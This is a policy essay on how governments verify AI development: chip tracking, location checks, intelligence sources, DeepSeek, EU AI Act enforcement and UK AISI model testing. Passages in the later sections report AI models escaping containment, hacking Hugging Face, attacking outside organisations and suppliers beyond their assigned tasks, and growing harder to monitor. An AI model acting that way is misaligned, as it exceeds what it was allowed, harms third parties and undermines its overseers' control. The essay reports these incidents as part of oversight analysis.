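*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and each chip starts in a known factory. The first step is to collect sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

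A sales record shows the first buyer, who may not be the final user. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips would need a little less power than the Horinger site, and a million would need more than Colossus 2. That range is too wide to help much in judging whether export controls work.

Prosecutions provide firmer evidence, but only about smugglers who got caught. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A federal indictment also alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Investigators can learn a lot from such cases about routes and intermediaries,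 but less about what the buyers did with the chips.

Chinese developers can also rent chips without importing any. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing it rents, since cloud providers don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like the unfinished rule on identifying cloud customers. The US government may have better secret estimates, but such a rule would still be a cheaper way to get the figure than espionage.

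### Can a chip report where it is?

Location checks are meant to reveal when a buyer has moved a chip to a forbidden country. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the check becomes unreliable if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this method as highly feasible but two to four years from being ready. It rates satellite navigation less favourably, which would require adding antennas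 to chips and is easy to fool.

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, had endorsed them only on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's bill.

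The checks could be weak. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the act as drafted would accept facility inspections, company statements, or timed signals. A company's statement about where its chips are is much weaker evidence than a signal from the chips. An amendment that Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed in June would have begun with a Commerce Department study of the options, so useful data could take some time to arrive.

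Companies disagree about whether the technology works, at least in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it.

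Location checks would cover American chips but not Huawei's, and they wouldn't show what a chip was computing or for whom. Another measure in the bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Companies would no longer file licence applications for the sales it prevented, and those applications are among the better records of what Chinese companies own. Congress may decide that stopping the sales is worth losing these records, but officials would then depend more on location checks and on catching smugglers.

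### Money, messages and people

Large AI projects leave financial records. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the 100-megawatt site in the example would cost $3.8 billion. A listed company would struggle to hide that from its shareholders, though a government could spread it over several budgets. Procurement notices and local announcements can help date a project. At Horinger, a local government notice showed that one building had completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, which helped analysts estimate when it would open. These records don't show whether the money has produced a good model.

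Intercepted messages can reveal things that images and accounts can't. An email between two engineers might show that a training run has failed, or that managers have decided to keep a model internal. But an agency has to know whose messages to look for, get past the encryption and pick out the few messages that matter. Those messages may also be inaccurate, as when a manager exaggerates progress to a superior. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how well interception would work, and nobody without access to secret capabilities could do so with much confidence.

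Many people know something about a large project, including researchers, chip suppliers and the technicians who maintain its cooling. A cooling technician could confirm that a hall is full of AI chips, but probably couldn't say whether the model running on them is any good. The few researchers who could say are harder to recruit and easier for their own government to watch.

Agencies can also follow specialists from a distance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that the people who matter to frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. Agencies would notice if a group of them moved to the same city or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.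 Silence is a less reliable sign in AI, because companies often stop publishing for commercial reasons. China's travel restrictions on AI staff also give foreigners fewer chances to meet them.

Human sources may be the only way to learn about new methods, because developing them can take too few chips for satellites to detect. Scher cites research suggesting that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Testing ideas at full scale takes many more chips, so a developer's physical footprint grows as it gets closer to a finished model.

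Whistleblowers can reveal a project that an agency didn't know to look for. Scher suggests secure channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. These incentives would probably bring in more reports, but also more invented ones. An employee who thinks the project protects the country has little reason to come forward.

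Open-source researchers combine all these kinds of public traces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, which can be incomplete or out of date. Open-source researchers can publish their calculations for others to correct, but they can't intercept messages or protect a secret informant.

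### What could governments have known about DeepSeek?

DeepSeek published a lot before it became famous. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, came with a detailed account of how to make a model cheaper to run, and set off a price war among Chinese companies. In a paper that August, its staff described a computing cluster with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In November DeepSeek previewed the reasoning model that became R1, and on 26 December it released V3, which it used to build R1.

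DeepSeek's technical report on V3 said that training had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people later took it as the whole cost of building the model.

Anyone could have checked the figure against the rest of the report. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb used earlier for M4 gives:

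6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing this by 2.788 million chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. That is a third of the 10¹⁵ assumed in the example above, and ordinary for a training run. Scher and colleagues estimate a similar total for R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, though this doesn't prove that they are true.

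The run would have been very hard to see from space. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 2,048 chips need about 3 megawatts, well below the size at which satellites reliably identify a data centre. The 100-megawatt site in the example could have done the same training more than 60 times in 90 days. A government would have learned much more about the run from DeepSeek's papers than from photographs of its buildings.

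Officials could have learned from export records that Chinese companies owned capable chips, but not how many had reached DeepSeek or whether it also had smuggled ones. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 US export controls, and could sell it there legally until the US tightened the rules in October 2023.

DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington with its apparently low cost and its timing, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. What the intelligence agencies told officials beforehand is still secret, so the public surprise doesn't prove that the agencies missed it.

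How many chips DeepSeek has is still in dispute. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China. In June, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both statements could be true, since a company can own chips that it didn't use for a particular model.

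A leaked transcript has since added claims from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about the company's computing resources and Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares some of these claims with technical papers and supply-chain data. Liang should know more about these subjects than any outside analyst, but he also has reasons to influence what investors and foreign governments believe.

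### How estimates go wrong

The American assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion is one of the best-documented intelligence failures. In October 2002, US agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission examined the errors in detail in 2005.

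One error was relying on a single source. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came almost entirely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. American analysts mostly had to work from reports passed on by German intelligence, and warnings about his reliability did not change the assessment. Curveball had been seeking asylum and later admitted he had made the story up. A government that offered asylum to AI whistleblowers would have to expect some invented stories too.

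Like the reports on distillation, public estimates of AI compute have a milder version of this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten's chip totals and Globaia's map both rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement with Epoch AI doesn't confirm Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI publishes its methods, so its mistakes are easier to find than Curveball's inventions were.

Another error was mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent reasons as the analyst would. Many analysts thought that Saddam Hussein would have cooperated fully with inspectors if Iraq had nothing to hide. The inspectors who questioned him after the war concluded that he had wanted Iran to believe Iraq might still have weapons of mass destruction. An American analyst might similarly assume that any country serious about AI would build something like Colossus 2, and take its absence from China as a sign that China lacks ambition. A shortage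 of chips or a preference for several smaller sites would explain the absence at least as well.

Past deception also made analysts too suspicious. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991, and US agencies had underestimated it, so in 2002 they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful hiding. Chinese developers may also mislead outsiders, for example by exaggerating what they have done with domestic chips to please Beijing or discourage export controls, or by understating their compute to protect a smuggler. Tech Buzz China is right to ask whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it says, but doubts about the claim are not evidence that it is false.

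Some specialists got part of the Iraqi case right, but they were in the minority. The CIA believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, while experts at the Energy Department, who knew much more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. In AI, the equivalent experts are engineers who have trained large models, and most of them work for companies with an interest in what intelligence agencies conclude.

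Analysts can easily mistake more frequent observation for more activity, as happened with satellite images of Iraq. In 2002, analysts saw more activity at suspected chemical sites, but American satellites had also begun to photograph those sites more often, which could account for some of the increase. The same mistake is possible with data centres. Epoch AI's count rose from 86 in September 2026 to 99 in early December. Some of those 13 sites may be new, but others may have been running for months before anyone looked.

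## What can a government require of foreign developers that sell in its market?

A developer that sells an AI model in the European Union usually has to record how much compute it used to train the model and give regulators the figure if they ask. Analysts who rely on satellite images have to guess it. EU officials have no authority over a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia, but they can set terms for selling to the EU's 450 million residents. Similarly, a country can refuse imported cars that fail its crash tests without visiting the foreign factory.

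The EU applied this principle to personal data in 2018 and to AI models in its AI Act of 2024. The act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even for free. The European Commission explains in its guidance that this applies wherever they are established.

### What developers have to write down

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation of a model's training, testing and evaluation results. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An annex lists the minimum the documentation must contain, including the number of parameters, the origin of the training data, the compute used and how long training took. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of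 General-Purpose AI Models*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the article's text.

Free open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement but still need a copyright policy and a data summary, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The exemption matters for China because its developers publish the weights of many of their models. Some of these models may not qualify, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licences make large users negotiate separate terms, as some newer Chinese licences do.

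The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

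MiniMax's M4 is probably above the threshold. The earlier estimate for its pre-training was 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and reinforcement learning adds about 20%, for a total of 1.7 × 10²⁵. But that estimate used Alibaba's figure of 36 trillion training tokens. If MiniMax used fewer than about 21 trillion, M4 would be below the threshold. Only MiniMax knows how many it used, and under the act the Commission relies on developers to notify it when a model exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, is well below it.

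Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the documentation and answers officials' questions on the provider's behalf. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54* shows that a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. A resignation could therefore alert officials to a problem they had not thought to ask about.

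### What the Commission can demand

These duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them.

| Article | What it provides | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| 54 | Authorised representative in the EU | 2 August 2025 |
| 55 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 |
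| 91 | Commission requests for documents and information | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | Commission evaluations of a model | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | Orders to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |
| 101 | Fines | 2 August 2026 |

Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask for a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Because requests must serve that purpose, an official could ask how DeepSeek protects its weights but would struggle to justify a question about a contract with the Chinese army. The act's confidentiality rules also restrict what officials can do with the answers, so the Commission's AI Office couldn't simply forward them to a defence ministry.

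Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, so a developer might argue that online access is enough. If testers had only online access, the developer could see every question they asked.

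A provider that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

On paper, the EU can now demand more from OpenAI than the US government can, because no US federal law requires a developer to hand over a model for testing. The EU's power is less useful for early warning, because providers can release a model without the Commission's approval.

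### Who signed the code of practice

Most leading American developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary, standard way of showing that they comply. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are not on the list.

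Developers that sign the code regularly give the AI Office information. Under the safety chapter, they must send it a report on each systemic-risk model by the time of release and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. In return, they can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Officials therefore have to do more work to get information from Chinese developers, about whom they already know less.

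### What Brussels has asked for so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

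Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the safety questions. She later said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so Chinese developers may have been among them.

The next requests concerned accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out and hacked the sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

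The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, contributed some of the questions. A complete answer would include any breaches that the companies haven't made public. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

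In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced any fine or any evaluation under Article 92. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The duty to report incidents may not have worked well in July. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the act, so the complaint may be about timing.

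### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Two data protection authorities questioned DeepSeek well before the AI Act's duties began. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Italy's authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot. It asked what personal data they collected, where the data came from, what legal basis they had for using it and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what data they had used to train the model and how they informed people whose data they had scraped from the web.

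The Garante allowed 20 days for a reply, but the companies answered almost immediately. They said they did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to them. By then the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores. On 30 January, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient, ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. The Garante had learned almost nothing about DeepSeek's data. Italians could still download the model's weights, and many could reportedly still reach the website.

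DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which opened a separate case in June 2025 over whether the chatbot adequately warned users that it could give false answers. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek was evidently willing by then to answer to an Italian regulator, but promising better warnings is much easier for a company than giving an account of its training data.

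South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek similar questions on 31 January 2025. Within two weeks, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law. On the commission's advice, it suspended new downloads of the app on 15 February, but existing users could keep using it.

The commission also analysed the app's internet traffic and found that it was communicating with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April, it reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance cloud affiliate. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface, and that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent. The app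 returned to Korean stores on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

Korea may have got more information from DeepSeek because it offered the company a clear way to return to the market, whereas the Garante's order had no end date. Or DeepSeek may have taken better legal advice by February. The Korean commission learned about a business relationship that no test of R1's weights could have revealed, but it learned nothing about DeepSeek's chips or unreleased models, which it had no reason to ask about under privacy law.

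### Representatives in Korea, exclusion in China

Since 22 January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required large foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a domestic representative. One test of size is an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative gives officials someone to write to, which the Garante lacked. However, the maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

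China sets stricter conditions but probably learns less from them. A foreign company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public would face the same security assessment and filing as a Chinese one, and the Cyberspace Administration can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to China, so they have nothing to file. Apple turned to Alibaba when it wanted AI features for iPhones in China, and Chinese officials won't learn about American models from an Alibaba filing.

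### Can a developer simply leave?

A developer can avoid a government's questions by not selling in its market. It can also launch elsewhere first, as Google did in 2023 when it brought its Bard chatbot to the EU almost four months after the United States. Meta did not license its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, to individuals or companies based in the EU, though they could still use products built on them. The EU can get access late even without a launch delay. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (September 2026) reported that the EU waited three months for that model.

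But leaving a large market is expensive. Suppose a developer sells €20 billion a year worldwide, a fifth of it in the EU. The maximum fine would be €600 million, or about eight weeks of its EU sales. Paying that would cost much less than leaving for good, and answering the questions would cost even less. OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2023, when the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service after about four weeks.

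By the same calculation, a company that earns little in Europe has more reason to leave. If a company had worldwide sales of €100 million but only €2 million in the EU, the maximum fine of €15 million would equal seven and a half years of its EU sales. The Commission might also struggle to collect the fine from a company with no European assets. Market rules therefore work best on developers that make a lot of money in Europe, and most of those developers are American.

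American developers can also ask their own government for help. The US administration criticised the code of practice in 2025 and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A country smaller than the EU would find that kind of pressure harder to resist.

### Internal models and free downloads

The rules may not cover internal models at all. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers seems to fall under that exclusion.

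Under the act's preamble, a company can also place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which presumably include every frontier model. But the act defines "putting into service" as use in the EU, so a model used only by engineers in San Francisco or Hangzhou is probably still exempt.

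The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models escaped during testing, will test this. Lawyers told reporters in October that the act's research exemption covers such tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. The Commission's better argument may be that both companies already sell systemic-risk models and must keep those models secure, so it can ask how they contain models in general. If that argument succeeds, the EU will be able to learn something about the internal work of any company that sells frontier models in Europe, though this route won't help it learn about developers that sell nothing there.

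Open-weight models pose another difficulty because copies already downloaded in Europe remain even if the developer leaves the market or regulators order a recall. If a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a European business that builds the model into a product as the model's provider. Officials could then question that business, but it wouldn't know how the Chinese or American developer had trained the model.

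Regulators worry that European businesses may also have such a model without knowing it (Hodge, 2026, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*). The EU doesn't have to wait for the developers, because its cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

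### Who reads the answers?

The AI Office has few people to check what developers send. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. She said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds. The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs.

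In an open letter to EU leaders in November, campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Compute seems a good place to start, because a developer can avoid the systemic-risk duties by reporting a figure just below 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

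An engineer could do some of this checking easily. If the developer of an open-weight model reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the engineer could check the figure with the rule of thumb used earlier for M4, taking the number of parameters from the weights and the number of training tokens from the developer's report. But a dishonest developer could understate the tokens too. To catch that, officials would need the training logs or the data centre's bills. They could request these under Article 91 but might have trouble authenticating them from Brussels.

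## How do other governments learn about American developers?

The EU has leverage when it questions OpenAI because it has a law and a large market. Britain has probably tested more unreleased American models than any other foreign government, despite having a smaller market and no comparable law. Developers give UK AISI, the British testing institute, access to their models because it asks. This is consulted access, which the institute can't require.

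### Britain's access by agreement

UK AISI started work in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex (2025). American companies have practical reasons to cooperate. The institute's specialists find faults that company staff have missed, and a clean result from a government tester is more credible than one from the developer. The British government's goodwill also matters to companies with offices in the UK, especially Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

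Britain and OpenAI signed a memorandum in July 2025 that provides for more sharing of technical information but isn't legally binding. In practice, Britain's AI Security Institute gets much more than a customer does. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI provided tools and details of their safeguards that are not public. It did that work alongside CAISI, its American counterpart.

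| American model | When UK AISI tested it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024, before release | That the test took place and that the US institute received the results |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, when only selected organisations could use it | Success rates on hacking tasks and simulated attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026, before release | How often it attacked targets outside its task |
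| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10–13 November 2026, about a week before release | Success rate, time and cost of breaking into a simulated network |

The AI Security Institute identified models only by colours in its first results, in May 2024, but by September 2026 it was naming models and criticising them. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model, when asked only to complete a hacking test, attacked outside software suppliers more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. All the attacks were simulated, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI still lent the institute its next model in November, which suggests that an unflattering report doesn't end the relationship, though outsiders can't tell what the institute agreed to leave out.

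### What the institute learned about GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in its earlier networks, the institute did not plant a weakness for models to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in the summer, failed every time.

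Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still manage 12 in a row about one time in twenty:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The success rates therefore can't show which Astra model is better, but the newer one was almost three times as fast and cost well under half as much.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security team was watching, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The results are good evidence that the model can take over a hardened network from inside, weaker evidence that it can get in from outside, and no evidence that it can avoid detection.

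Britain could not have learned this as an ordinary customer, because OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of the work. The institute also got the model before the public did, and could check OpenAI's claim that it was "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own scale. The institute found that its results supported the rating. But a government can't learn from this kind of test how much compute OpenAI used, how it trained the model or what it has kept internal.

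The institute can also give American and Chinese models the same test. China's Kimi K3 finished a 32-step network attack once in ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the same attack three times and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so on this one test K3 was roughly level with an American model five months older.

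A developer that lends out a dangerous model has to trust the borrower's security. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026). American companies had similar accidents in the same months, which left them little room to criticize AISI, but the accident would still have given a company or the White House a reason to refuse access if either wanted one.

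### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. About 200 organisations eventually had access, including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The trade site TeckNexus reports in *Anthropic Mythos Model* that UK AISI was at first the only recipient outside the United States. TeckNexus also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies and organisations.

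*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the European Commission spent weeks asking for access to the model without getting it. This was in the spring, before the Commission could use its enforcement powers under the AI Act. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office. Rivalry between developers can evidently help a foreign government, since a company may gain favour by offering what its competitor has refused.

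Anthropic also refused a request from a Chinese think tank, according to Nihon Wire, a small news site relaying a Japanese report. The refusal fits Anthropic's public position that leading developers shouldn't give the Chinese government access to their models.

### What happens when Washington objects

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, applied to foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, which the order didn't name. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the disruption to its business.

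Friendly governments received no publicly known exemption. They also had nobody to appeal to, because their agreements were with Anthropic, but the US government made the decision.

The shutdown affected Americans too, which probably helped to end it quickly. A future one may not. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' nationality and citizenship. If a company can identify its foreign users, Washington can cut them off without disrupting service for Americans.

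In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished reviewing them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). UK AISI regained access after 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model to the institute within the previous month, so the White House request may not have been the only obstacle.

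Britain could lose most of the benefit of early access if it waits until US agencies have finished with a model. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before launch. If US agencies took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and the developer then launched immediately, Britain would get the model on the same day as everybody else.

British politicians disagree about whether a law would help. In November a House of Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy. It warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, replied on the BBC in December that a British law on its own could cause the country to lose access to foreign technology, according to Business Quarter's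 *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Reynolds has a point, because a company can launch late in Britain or not at all. But the September episode weakens the case for relying on goodwill. The White House made a request, and a company legally required to submit its models in Britain could have cited that duty when declining. A British law would help much less against a binding American order like June's, which a company based in California has to obey.

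### Countries with less to offer

Japan is a rich market and an American ally. Its AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, when the company opened an office in Tokyo. Such a memorandum makes it easier to ask for a model but doesn't oblige the company to provide one. The institute tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 without needing anyone's permission.

Kenya has far less to bargain with. It has no frontier developer, and losing its market would matter little to an American company. Kenyan officials can buy the same filtered services as any customer, download open-weight models if they can afford to run them, and read what developers and richer governments publish.

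Other governments do have one source of their own, the companies in their countries that supply American developers. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Nairobi for a contractor called Sama labelled descriptions of violence and abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for harmful text. A Kenyan official who had asked Sama about the contract could have learned what OpenAI was working on well before ChatGPT appeared. Governments of countries that supply data, chips or electricity to AI companies could ask similar questions, though a supplier that answers them freely may lose the business.

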